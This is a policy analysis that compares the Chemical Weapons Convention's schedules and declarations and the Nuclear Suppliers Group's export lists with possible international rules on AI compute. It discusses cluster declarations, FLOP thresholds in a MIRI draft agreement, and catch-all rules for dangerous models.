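Schedule 2 requires the most detailed declaration for ordinary industry. A state gives the site's name, owner and address. For each plant that exceeds the threshold, it gives the building, the main activities, and whether the plant works only with the listed chemical or is "multi-purpose". For each chemical, it reports how much the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for what purposes. A company that uses the chemical on site specifies the type of product it makes, and one that sells it specifies the kind of buyer or, for direct exports, the countries.

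The declaration also includes the plant's production capacity for each Schedule 2 chemical, which the British guidance notes describe as the most the plant could make if it made nothing else, ran at maximum yield and never stopped. An inspector can compare capacity with reported output and ask what the plant did the rest of the time. The same comparison would be useful for clusters. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example, running all year at 40% of peak, would perform about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If the owner had declared only the 90-day training run of $3 \times 10^{25}$, three-quarters of the year's computing would still need an explanation, such as inference for customers.

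#### Past and future

States report each year's activities within 90 days after the year ends. For Schedule 2 and 3 sites, they also report the next year's plans at least 60 days before that year begins. If a company later plans additional activities, the state must declare them at least five days before they start. For Schedule 1, states report annual plans at least 90 days before the year begins, and report new facilities or changes to existing ones at least 180 days in advance.

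The five-day rule lets companies respond to new orders without making the annual plan meaningless. AI developers would probably need a similar rule, since few could list next year's training runs 60 days before the year begins. But five days is short if inspectors have to install equipment or examine code before a run.

#### National totals

Each state also declares its total national production, imports and exports of every Schedule 2 and 3 chemical, with trade broken down by partner country. The Schedule 2 totals also include processing and consumption. In Britain, companies below the Schedule 2 threshold for site declarations must still supply figures for these totals. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations each year to collect all this information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Failing to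 return the form without a reasonable excuse is an offence, as is knowingly giving false information.

#### Quantity bands and other protection for secrets

States report actual amounts for Schedule 2 chemicals, but for Schedule 3 sites they choose from five bands: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000. A competitor who saw the form could not work out a plant's exact market share. The lowest band runs from the declaration threshold to the inspection threshold, so the form still shows whether inspectors may visit. States also use bands for sites in the fourth tier, where the widest band covers everything above 10,000 tonnes.

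Other governments see less than the OPCW. On request, they receive a list of declared Schedule 2 sites with their owners, addresses, main activities and chemical names. The list leaves out current production capacity, amounts and purposes. In Britain, companies also choose one of four confidentiality levels for their data. Even at the lowest level, "not restricted", the OPCW must ask for the company's permission through the national authority before it releases anything.

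Similar bands could make it easier for states to declare clusters. A government could report that a data centre holds between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents without revealing the exact number to rivals. But a band this wide would hide a tenfold expansion, and AI companies can expand faster than most chemical plants. The exact chip register in the MIRI draft would not allow this secrecy.

### How well the declarations work

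At the end of 2024 there were 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 states, 4,617 of them in the fourth tier. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections that year, down from 241 per year before the pandemic.

| Tier | Declarable facilities | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years to visit all at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
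| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

The tiers are meant to concentrate visits on the upper levels. Inspectors choose Schedule 2 sites according to risk, and use weighted random selection for Schedule 3 and the fourth tier. In these two lower tiers, a state need not accept more inspections per year than three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. India declared 642 such sites for 2023, so inspectors could visit at most about 3% of them in a year.

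The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, although 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention. Most of the problems were in the paperwork. After 108 of the 200 inspections, the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Mistakes in declarations also sent inspectors three times to a site that was not open to inspection.

States are also often late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that reported their 2025 activities by the deadline of 31 March 2026, including six that had nothing to declare. A year earlier, 76 states had reported on time, and 101 had reported by the following March. Kuwait sent in its declaration for 2024 a year late. States are more punctual in declaring future plans. Of the 41 with plans to declare for 2025, 39 sent at least part of their declarations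 on time (OPCW, 2025). These states tend to have larger chemical industries and probably better-staffed authorities.

The Convention had 193 members at the end of 2024, so about 90 of them filed no declaration of past activities. Most presumably had nothing to declare, but the OPCW cannot infer this from a missing declaration, because a "nil declaration" is voluntary. An AI agreement could easily avoid this ambiguity by requiring every member to file, even if it has nothing to report.

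#### Imports and exports that do not match

With the national totals, the OPCW can compare what exporting and importing states declare. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a discrepancy occurs when one state declares a transfer above the threshold that its partner does not declare, or when both declare it but their figures differ by more than the threshold. If the exporter of a Schedule 3 chemical reports 130 tonnes and the importer reports 95, the 35-tonne difference is a discrepancy because it exceeds the 30-tonne threshold.

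Most of the larger transfers do not match by this definition. For 2023, states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the threshold, and 567 of them, or 70%, showed discrepancies. That is almost no improvement on 2019, when the figure was 581 of 817, or 71%. The OPCW has tried to help states resolve discrepancies. Its *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) includes an annex of about 25 pages on how to do so, and officials from 16 countries met in Madrid in October 2024 to exchange advice, according to the OPCW (2025).

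A mismatch is rarely a sign of a weapons programme. One likely cause is sales through traders. Under the British guidance notes, manufacturers exclude from their direct exports anything they sell to a British trader who then exports it. Unless the trader also reports the sale, the importing country's figure will have no matching export figure. India requires importers and exporters to file their own declarations even if they manufacture nothing.

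Schedule 1 does not have this problem. Both sides reported 28 of the 29 transfers that states declared for 2023. There are few transfers, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a shipment, so they have to agree on the details in advance. This is encouraging for advanced AI chips, which come from a few manufacturers and can carry serial numbers. However, a chip may pass through a server maker and a reseller in different countries before it reaches a data centre, which raises the trader problem again. Advance notice from both sides would probably help more than a better annual form.

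Concealment is harder to deal with than carelessness. Since 2014 the OPCW has raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, and 19 were still unresolved at the end of 2024. Syria amended its initial declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and work on six agents. Better thresholds would not have prevented these omissions, because chemical weapons must be declared in any quantity.

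### Does any AI chip have "little or no" permitted use?

Under the chemical criteria, a chip would belong in the top tier if it posed a high risk and had little or no permitted use. People disagree widely about the risk, but it is easier to judge how much permitted use a chip has.

The permitted uses of AI compute depend on what an agreement prohibits, and states have not agreed on any prohibition. The MIRI draft is about as strict as a proposal can be without banning the chips themselves, but it would still let owners use their chips in declared facilities to run existing models and train small ones. An H100 could therefore be in lawful use all day under that draft, and any looser agreement would permit more uses.

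Even if manufacturers designed a chip solely for training very large models, it would still have permitted uses. It could train a weather model, or many small models below whatever ceiling the agreement set, although its owner might find this wasteful.

Considering clusters instead of single chips does not help either. A tonne of sarin has no more peaceful use than a gram, but a cluster of 100,000 chips has far more peaceful use than one chip, since its owner can use it to answer questions from millions of customers or rent it out in small parts.

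One plausible exception would arise if an agreement required every AI chip to contain a device that records or limits its use. There would then be almost no lawful reason to have a chip with that device disabled. Inspectors might need a few for testing, much as Schedule 1 allows small amounts of nerve agent for research on protection against it. This category will remain hypothetical until such devices exist and states require them.

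All ordinary AI hardware therefore belongs in the lower tiers. Large-scale commercial production separates Schedule 3 from Schedule 2, and the leading AI chips are mass-produced, which points to Schedule 3. But under this criterion, a new chip could start in Schedule 2 while only a few thousand existed and move to the looser Schedule 3 once the factory had made a million, just when there were enough for very large training runs. Looser control makes sense for phosgene, because strict control would be costly for industry and phosgene doesn't become more useful as a weapon when plastic sales grow.

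The fourth tier is a better model for data centres. A state would declare a data centre for its capacity, whatever models it was running, as it now declares a plant that could make more dangerous chemicals than it currently does. The comparison is weaker for inspection. Converting a chemical plant takes work on pipes and vessels, and inspectors can take samples to look for Schedule 1 chemicals. An operator can switch a cluster from inference to training by loading different software, and neither activity leaves a residue. Plants in the fourth tier are currently inspected every 32 years on average, and visits that rare would reveal very little about a data centre.

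### Training runs in the top tier

Some training runs, such as further training a model to help its users make nerve agents, would have little or no permitted use under almost any agreement. A government laboratory might still want such a model to test its defences. That case would suit the rules of Schedule 1, which require an approved facility, a stated purpose, a strict limit and inspections from the start.

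A threshold in FLOP would not identify these runs, because further training can take very little compute. States would have to define them by purpose or by the data used. They would also have to leave out the exemption for laboratories that make less than 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical in a year. The exemption is tolerable for chemicals because 100 grams is far too little for an army to use, but a small training run can produce a model that anyone can copy.

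Training runs on biological data resemble Schedule 2 chemicals. They may pose a significant risk, and drug companies use them, though on a smaller scale than general-purpose models are used. President Biden's order set the reporting threshold for these runs a thousand times lower than the general one, the same ratio as between the Schedule 2 thresholds for BZ and the part B precursors.

The largest general-purpose runs are the hardest to place. If danger increases with training compute, which is the premise of laws with compute thresholds, these runs are the most dangerous. They also have the greatest commercial use, because companies pay for them to sell the resulting models. For most chemicals, danger and civilian use lead to the same schedule. Sarin, for example, is very dangerous and industry does not need it. Where the two criteria conflict, as with phosgene, the drafters of the Convention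 gave priority to industry. Following that precedent would put a frontier training run in Schedule 3, where the company would report quantities in broad bands and have a small chance of being inspected.

People who believe a single training run could end in catastrophe will find this absurd, while those who see training as an ordinary industrial activity may think it about right. The chemical criteria cannot settle the disagreement, because the states that wrote them had already seen the harm they wanted to prevent and agreed on what it was.

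### The hundredfold gap in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sets a reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP, bans runs above $10^{24}$, and would require inspectors to approve every run in between. That gap is ten times wider than the one in Schedule 2, which lies between the thresholds for reporting and possible inspection. Schedule 2 forbids no amount, and the draft has no equivalent of the 228 Schedule 2 sites that states declare but inspectors do not routinely visit.

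Schedule 1 is the closer parallel. A pharmaceutical laboratory must declare production above 100 grams a year and may not exceed 10 kilograms, which is also a hundredfold gap, and the whole range is open to inspection. But the Convention also limits each state's total to one tonne, whereas the MIRI ceiling applies to each run, so a state could carry out any number of runs just below the ceiling if the inspectors approved them.

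A laboratory that moves from 100 grams to 10 kilograms needs more ingredients, larger equipment and, usually, time. A training run crosses its hundredfold gap much faster. The cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass $10^{22}$ FLOP in under three hours and could reach $10^{24}$ in 12 days. An annual report on past activities would come too late to stop such a run, so the gap is useful only if developers must report before they start, as the draft requires.

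The gap also shrinks as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI assumes, a tenfold gap lasts about two years and a hundredfold gap a little over four. After that, a run at the reporting threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained at the ceiling when the agreement began. If the draft's ban on research into better methods failed and the thresholds did not change, every run between them would produce a model at least that capable, and the only remaining safeguard would be the inspectors' decision to approve or refuse the run.

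## What a list leaves out: general prohibitions and catch-all rules

Chlorine is not listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, yet governments have condemned its use in Syria as a breach of the treaty. They could because the Convention bans chemical weapons in general terms and uses the schedules only to direct routine reporting and inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a weaker rule for unlisted items. States negotiating an agreement on AI compute would have to decide whether to supplement their thresholds with such a rule.

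### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Convention, as published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. Every toxic chemical and precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose that the Convention does not prohibit and holds it in "types and quantities" consistent with that purpose. Lawyers and diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, points out that the rule makes prohibition the default, so anyone who holds a toxic chemical needs an exception.

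Article II has four exceptions: peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but it is a chemical weapon if soldiers fire it at an enemy.

An owner can't escape the ban just by claiming a good purpose, because the types and quantities held must also fit that purpose. A laboratory can explain a few grams of a poison as research material, but not a tonne. This helps inspectors, who can weigh a stock but can only infer what its owner intends.

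The OPCW's annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A state that filled shells with an unlisted poison would break the treaty and have to declare the shells as weapons. The schedules determine what ordinary companies must report and where inspectors go when nobody suspects a violation.

### Chlorine in Syria

The world produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, according to The Trench. The Convention's negotiators did not expect anyone to use chlorine as a weapon again after the First World War, and the volumes would have made any inspection scheme unworkable. A threshold low enough to reveal a few missing cylinders would have covered waterworks everywhere. Chlorine is an element, not an organic compound, so the fourth tier of chemical plants also leaves it out.

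In September 2014 the OPCW (2014) reported "compelling confirmation" that a toxic chemical had been used "systematically and repeatedly" as a weapon in villages in northern Syria. Its fact-finding mission concluded with high confidence that the chemical was chlorine, based on the behaviour of the gas, the victims' symptoms and their response to treatment.

Governments condemned the attacks even though chlorine is not on the schedules. The Security Council did so in March 2015 by 14 votes to none, with Venezuela abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2209 (2015), Security Council Condemns Use of Chlorine Gas* (2015). Russia, Syria's ally, voted in favor. That August, the Council noted in *Resolution 2235 (2015)* that any use of chlorine as a weapon by Syria would violate the Convention.

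Establishing who was responsible took much longer. The BBC's *Syrian air force behind 2018 chlorine attack on Saraqeb, OPCW finds* covers one such finding, about an attack that affected 12 people. The Syrian government had previously denied using chlorine. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) published its investigators' findings on an attack at Kafr Zeita more than nine years earlier. After reviewing more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, they found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder, which released chlorine about 300 metres from a hospital and injured 35 people whom the investigators could name. Syria first cooperated with the team after President Assad fled the country in December 2024. The team has no authority to rule that Syria broke the Convention, which is for the OPCW's member states to decide.

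The general purpose criterion thus gave governments a legal basis for condemning the attacks but no warning of them. Nobody has to declare ordinary stocks of chlorine, so inspectors had no routine report that might have revealed a diversion.

### Kelle's criticism of lists

Alexander Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, wrote the 2022 study *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He accepts that the schedules are useful for verification but argues that no list can fully carry out a general prohibition.

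The main evidence is the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. An amendment that took effect that June had added Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, in families that cover roughly 300 billion theoretically possible molecules. The poison used on Navalny was not among them, although it shared structural features with two of the new entries.

Broad entries are also harder to apply in practice. A chemist can check whether a molecule fits the description of a family, but many of the officials who apply the rules are not chemists. They would prefer a list of names, but nobody can list billions of molecules. Software could help them, though states would first have to agree on which tools to trust. The general purpose criterion may be even harder to apply, because it requires officials to judge what someone intends to do with a chemical.

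Kelle recommends that states reaffirm the criterion and make clear that it covers more than the use of chemical weapons between states. The negotiators of the 1980s were thinking mainly of war, while recent cases include assassinations and terrorism. A government under suspicion has an interest in treating the schedules as complete, and according to The Trench, Russia tends to emphasise them over the criterion, including in its position on chlorine.

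The Navalny case is good evidence that lists are incomplete, but weaker evidence that a longer list would have helped. Using an unlisted nerve agent as a weapon was already illegal, as Sanders-Zakre (2019) noted in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* about the earlier Novichok attack in Britain. A state willing to poison someone is also unlikely to have declared the poison just because it was on a schedule.

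Enforcement was the larger problem. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states used the Convention's clarification procedure to put four questions to Russia. Russia replied with a long compilation of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address the questions. The Convention also allows members to request a challenge inspection of a site where they suspect a violation. Members had not requested one when Kelle wrote, and Kelle doubted that an inspection would yield more than circumstantial evidence.

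### The catch-all rule for nuclear exports

The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its rule for unlisted items in Göteborg in 2004, according to the group's history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Under the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), members should require a licence for an unlisted export if the buyer intends, or may intend, to use it for a "nuclear explosive activity". That term includes research and design as well as building and testing a bomb. A company could therefore export an unlisted pump to a brewery without a nuclear export licence, but would need one if the pump might be going to a weapons laboratory.

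This catch-all control depends on purpose, like the general purpose criterion, but its legal effect is much smaller. It prohibits nothing by itself. Each government decides under its own licensing practices how much suspicion is enough to require a licence and whether to approve the sale. Like the rest of the guidelines, the control applies only to exports.

The catch-all also does not create an international declaration. Members notify one another when they refuse to export an item on the dual-use list, but the guidelines only encourage them to share information about refusals under the catch-all. A buyer turned down in one country might therefore succeed in another whose officials never heard of the refusal.

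A similar rule for AI chips could help a government stop a shipment of older, unlisted chips to a secret cluster, but other governments would not learn from the rule that the cluster existed.

### The case for a general obligation on AI

If states agreed only to declare every training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP, a developer could lawfully stop just below the threshold or get around it by distillation. Another government that learned the resulting model was dangerous could complain, but it could not say that anyone had broken the agreement. The Security Council could say that the use of chlorine as a weapon broke the Convention because the Convention's ban did not depend on the schedules.

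Small training runs, like chlorine, are too common to list. Companies, universities and hobbyists routinely adapt existing models, and a threshold low enough to catch every harmful run would overwhelm inspectors with declarations of harmless ones. A general obligation could cover the harmful runs without requiring everyone else to report.

The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission designate models below its threshold. This power works because a single regulator oversees companies that offer models in Europe. The United States and China would be unlikely to give an international body the same discretion over their companies.

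#### No agreed list of permitted purposes

The main objection is that states have no AI equivalent of the Convention's "purposes not prohibited", because they have not agreed on what to ban. They could write four exceptions for chemicals because they had agreed to ban the use of toxicity as a weapon. Many governments want AI for surveillance, military planning or breaking into foreign computer networks, and would refuse to sign a text that banned their own programmes.

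Copying the Convention's exceptions for peaceful purposes would not solve this, because nearly every commercial training run has an industrial or research purpose and would be permitted. That may be acceptable to someone worried mainly about terrorists, but not to the MIRI researchers, who fear that a company with entirely peaceful intentions will build a system nobody can control. An exception based on intentions would cover that company as well as a harmless one.

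The objection is strong against a general ban on dangerous AI but weaker against a few narrow prohibitions. For example, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have already promised not to help anyone make chemical weapons, and they could agree that training a model for that purpose breaks the promise. States could start with such cases and use thresholds for the rest of AI, although the general rule would then cover much less than the chemical one does.

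### Testing three general rules on a small training run

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant with $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a third of the declaration threshold, using a new method that works better than expected. After training, its staff discover that the model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The company did not want this ability and has not yet released the model.

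#### A prohibited capability

States could agree that nobody may develop or possess a model able to break into such networks unaided. This rule would cover the coding assistant regardless of its training compute or the company's intent. But the company would be in breach as soon as training ended, before its staff had tested the model. A workable version would need a grace period in which the company could report the model and then secure or delete it.

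Similarly, the Convention does not count a plant as a weapons factory for unavoidably producing a banned chemical as a by-product, as long as the chemical makes up no more than 3% of the plant's output and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection. The 3% limit has no equivalent for AI models, because a dangerous ability cannot be expressed as a share of a model's output.

Proof would also be difficult. A model's performance in a test depends on the tools it has and how much effort the testers make, so two governments could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A company might miss the ability if it never tested for it. States would therefore have to make testing compulsory and decide which models to test. The obvious way to choose them is by training compute, so the rule would then need its own threshold.

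#### A prohibited purpose

A ban on training or using models for attacks on computer networks would be closer to the general purpose criterion. It would cover a small model that someone built for such attacks, but not the training of the coding assistant, because the company had a lawful purpose. The company could keep the model even after discovering what it could do, and would break the rule only if it later decided to use the model for an attack or to supply it to someone who would.

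The Convention's test of types and quantities would help less with AI models than it does with chemicals. A large stock of poison is evidence against its owner, but one copy of a model is enough for an attack, and more copies are easy to make. The type of training might still reveal a model's purpose. Thousands of practice break-ins to computer systems in the training data would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the model is an ordinary coding assistant.

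States could add a catch-all rule, like the nuclear one, that requires a licence to supply the model to others. But they would have to leave out the nuclear guidelines' exemption from software controls for software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. With that exemption, the company would need a licence to sell the model to one suspicious customer but not to publish it for everyone.

#### A duty to report whatever defeats the agreement's object

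The nuclear guidelines also contain a rule against evasion. The Nuclear Suppliers Group states that exporters should not defeat "the object of these controls" by selling a listed machine as separate parts. An AI agreement could require reporting of any activity that defeats its purpose, even if the activity is below every threshold.

If the aim were to keep governments informed about the most capable models, the company would have to report its coding assistant once the staff knew what it could do. Training the model would not have broken any rule, so the company would have less reason to hide the discovery than under a ban on the capability. Governments would still learn of the model only after it existed, and a report would be of little use if the company had already published the model.

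Vagueness is the main weakness. Under the suppliers' guidelines, governments will "continue to seek a workable definition" of component parts, which means they don't yet have one. Companies would have similar trouble deciding what defeats the object of an AI agreement. Cautious ones might report every surprising test result, while others would report nothing and later claim they had read the duty differently.

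A comparison with declared models would make the duty more precise. A developer could be required to report any model within perhaps two weeks of learning that it matched the weakest declared model on an agreed set of tests. States would have to agree on the tests, but not on which abilities are dangerous. This seems the most promising of the three rules for the coding assistant, although states would still need to ban specific purposes, because people who set out to build a harmful model would never report it.

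States would need to update the comparison regularly. At the rate of improvement that MIRI assumes, a run at one-tenth of the threshold would match the weakest declared model after about two years. Developers would then be reporting many models that were no longer surprising, unless states chose a stronger model for the comparison.

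## Nuclear lists: items defined by what they were designed for

Officials applying the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list judge what the manufacturer made an item for, whereas under a general prohibition they have to judge what its owner intends to do with it. Much of the evidence for the manufacturer's purpose is in the item itself, so a reactor vessel is recognisable whoever buys it. If AI chips were as recognisable, states could list them without choosing a performance threshold that faster chips would soon make obsolete.

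### From a treaty phrase to a list

The trigger list grew out of Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970. The article covers items "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. This material is plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, which has a larger share of easily split atoms than natural uranium. Treaty members may supply the items to a state without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material involved is under international safeguards. These are the inspections and accounting checks the IAEA uses to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

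The treaty never defines "especially designed or prepared". From 1971, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a meaning, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). They also wanted "fair commercial competition". If one government read the phrase narrowly, its companies could sell a pump without conditions while their foreign rivals could not. The group, which became known as the Zangger Committee, reached agreement in 1972, and the IAEA published the committee's list in 1974. The committee's decisions are not legally binding. It now has 39 members, including China, Russia and the United States.

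The committee defined the phrase by example. It listed types of nuclear plant and equipment, then described individual items in notes that grew longer as enrichment technology developed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took over parts of this list in 1978. In a 2025 brief on the group, Louis Reitmann of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) explains that the group was meant to include important suppliers outside the treaty, such as France.

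The group's account, which the IAEA published in May 2026, describes the trigger list as "illustrative". A government can therefore apply it to equipment that meets the design test but matches no entry. The guidelines explicitly reserve this right for reactors and for plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. A manufacturer can't escape control by altering a part so that it no longer fits its description, but two governments may disagree about whether the altered part still meets the test.

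### What a listed export triggers

Under the Zangger Committee's rules, an export to a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty triggers safeguards on the nuclear material that the item will process, use or produce. The buyer could therefore admit inspectors to an imported reactor but keep them out of a plant it had built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group closed this gap in 1992 by requiring safeguards on all of the receiving state's nuclear activities.

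The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) also require the receiving government to promise to protect the item from theft and not to use it for nuclear explosives. Anyone who re-exports the item must obtain the same promises from the next buyer. The conditions are stricter for equipment that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium, because both processes can produce material for a bomb.

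Governments have argued more about exceptions to these conditions than about which items are on the list. One exception covers exports that are essential for a reactor's safety, and another covers contracts that predate the 1992 rule. Reitmann describes how Russia used both to supply India, and China used an old agreement to supply reactors to Pakistan. Other members objected that the documents cited contained no real commitment to supply anything. States could attach similar conditions to AI chip sales, such as registration of the data centre that will house the chips, but old contracts would probably cause the same disputes.

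### A centrifuge rotor tube

A gas centrifuge is a thin cylinder that spins uranium gas at 300 metres per second or more. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, and the gas nearer the centre ends up with slightly more uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. An enrichment plant passes the gas through thousands of these machines.

The trigger list covers the spinning cylinder, or rotor tube, if it is especially designed or prepared for a centrifuge and meets three physical criteria. Its wall must be no thicker than 12 millimetres, its diameter between 75 and 650 millimetres, and its material very strong for its weight. An aluminium alloy qualifies if its tensile strength is at least 0.46 gigapascals. This list therefore uses numbers too, but meeting them is not enough, and a tube with the same measurements is not covered if it wasn't especially designed or prepared for a centrifuge.

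In the most famous dispute about such tubes, experts knew the measurements from the start but disagreed about the purpose. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across with walls of about 3.3 millimetres, which fit the present entry. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, while specialists at the US Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets of the same diameter, which Iraq already made. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of any purpose other than rockets. American investigators came to the same conclusion after the invasion.

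The guidelines point out that some centrifuge parts are easy to make from ordinary materials, but that a plant needs so many that the size of an order is good evidence of its purpose. Order size was poor evidence in Iraq's case, because an army also needs tens of thousands of rockets.

#### When the design reveals too little

Some materials have no design to examine, so their entries depend on the buyer's intended use rather than the manufacturer's purpose. Very pure graphite, for example, can slow neutrons in a reactor but also has industrial uses. The guidelines cover it only if it is for use in a reactor, and the exporting government decides whether it is. The same rule applies to heavy water, another reactor material.

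The Nuclear Suppliers Group, however, applies the same controls to centrifuges regardless of which element's isotopes they are meant to separate. A company may want a centrifuge for an element other than uranium, perhaps to make medical isotopes, but the equipment is very similar to that used for uranium. For laser separation, governments decide case by case whether to control equipment meant for other elements. The drafters evidently didn't expect one test to work for every technology.

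### The dual-use list

Iraq, a treaty member, built trigger-list items from unlisted equipment, and its purchases exposed a weakness in the design test. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, buying dual-use items for this purpose was a large part of the effort in Iraq's secret programme.

Rotor tubes show why the trigger list could not prevent this. They can be made on a flow-forming machine, which uses rollers to press metal into a thin cylinder. Before 1992 the suppliers' guidelines covered the tubes but not the machine. The Zangger Committee could not simply add the machine, because equipment with ordinary industrial uses is not especially designed for nuclear work. In 1990 a committee at the treaty's review conference had recommended that states coordinate controls on relevant items outside Article III.2, such as tritium, a form of hydrogen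 used in some nuclear weapons.

The dual-use list of 1992 covers flow-forming machines that have at least three rollers and can be computer-controlled. It also covers the moulds for shaping rotors with an inside diameter of 75 to 650 millimetres, the same range as in the trigger list. A state that can't buy rotor tubes now also needs a licence for the tools to make them.

The group's May 2026 account calls the dual-use list "definitive", in contrast to the illustrative trigger list. The dual-use entries are narrow and technical, and cover only items that are both "significant" and "controllable". An item's significance depends on how much it could contribute to a nuclear weapon or to nuclear activities outside safeguards. The account doesn't define "controllable", but Reitmann writes that the group's experts discuss removing items that have become too widely available to control. An item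 could therefore be removed from the list even if it is still just as useful for making a bomb.

The entry for radiation shielding windows is typical. A window is on the list only if its glass is denser than 3 grams per cubic centimetre, it is at least 100 millimetres thick and its viewing area exceeds 0.09 square metres. An exporter can check this with a ruler and a data sheet, without knowing why the manufacturer made the window. A window that fails any of the three tests needs a licence only under the catch-all rule.

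Design purpose still matters in the dual-use list, usually as a reason to exclude an item. Certain high-temperature furnaces are on the list unless they were designed for semiconductor wafers. Another entry excludes robots specially designed for non-nuclear industry, such as those that spray paint on cars. These exclusions let the suppliers write broader entries without burdening industries such as carmaking.

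An exact limit on a control list gives manufacturers a reason to build products that fall just short of it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a modest safeguard against this for machine tools. Its list includes milling machines that can position their tool to within 6 micrometres, and manufacturers of models rated between 6 and 8 micrometres should reconfirm the figure every eighteen months. A similar rule for AI chips would require manufacturers to retest chips that fall slightly short of a limit, which might identify those that later software makes fast enough to exceed it.

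Buyers of dual-use items face lighter conditions than buyers of trigger-list items. The receiving state does not have to place all its nuclear activities under safeguards, although exporting governments consider whether it does. The buyer states what the item is for and where it will be used, and promises not to use it for explosives or for nuclear activities outside safeguards. The exporting government judges whether the item suits the stated purpose.

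### Nuclear material too small to control

The guidelines do not cover small shipments of nuclear material. The limits below come from the July 2023 text and apply to exports to one country in one calendar year. The IAEA published a newer consolidated text in April 2026, but the only list change the Nuclear Suppliers Group announced for 2025 concerned a dual-use item. The table also gives the IAEA's "significant quantity" for comparison, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive.

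| Material | Outside the guidelines below | Significant quantity | Limit as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 50 grams | 8 kg | 1/160 |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | About 62 grams | 25 kg of uranium-235 | About 1/450 |
| Natural uranium | 500 kg | 10 tonnes | 1/20 |
| Depleted uranium | 1 tonne | 20 tonnes | 1/20 |
| Thorium | 1 tonne | 20 tonnes | 1/20 |

The limit for special fissionable material is 50 "effective grams", a unit that gives more weight to more dangerous material. For plutonium, an effective gram is an ordinary gram. For enriched uranium, the IAEA multiplies the mass $m$ by the square of the enrichment $e$:

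$$m_{\text{eff}} = m \times e^2.$$

At 90% enrichment, 50 effective grams is $50/0.9^2 \approx 62$ grams of uranium. At 4%, a typical level for power-station fuel, it is about 31 kilograms. Because the formula squares the enrichment, a shipment of reactor fuel can be about 500 times as heavy as one of weapon-grade uranium and count the same.

The guidelines also leave out plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, gram amounts in instrument sensors, and uranium or thorium that a government is satisfied will go only into products such as alloys or ceramics.

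A buyer who stayed just under the limit for natural uranium would need about twenty years to accumulate one significant quantity from a single supplier. Regulators can set such a margin because physicists know roughly how much material a bomb requires. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI model requires, so a small-quantity exemption for chips would have to be based on how much inspectors can handle or on a guess about future training methods.

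### From export controls to declarations

In May 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA board approved a model additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access. Each state can choose whether to conclude an additional protocol.

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* turned equipment lists into declaration lists, which it sets out in two annexes. Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials whose exports a state must report. In the version for a group of EU states, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, each report gives the identity and quantity of the items and where in the receiving state the buyer intends to use them. The exporting government approves a sale through an export licence, and an international body then learns from the report where to look for the items.

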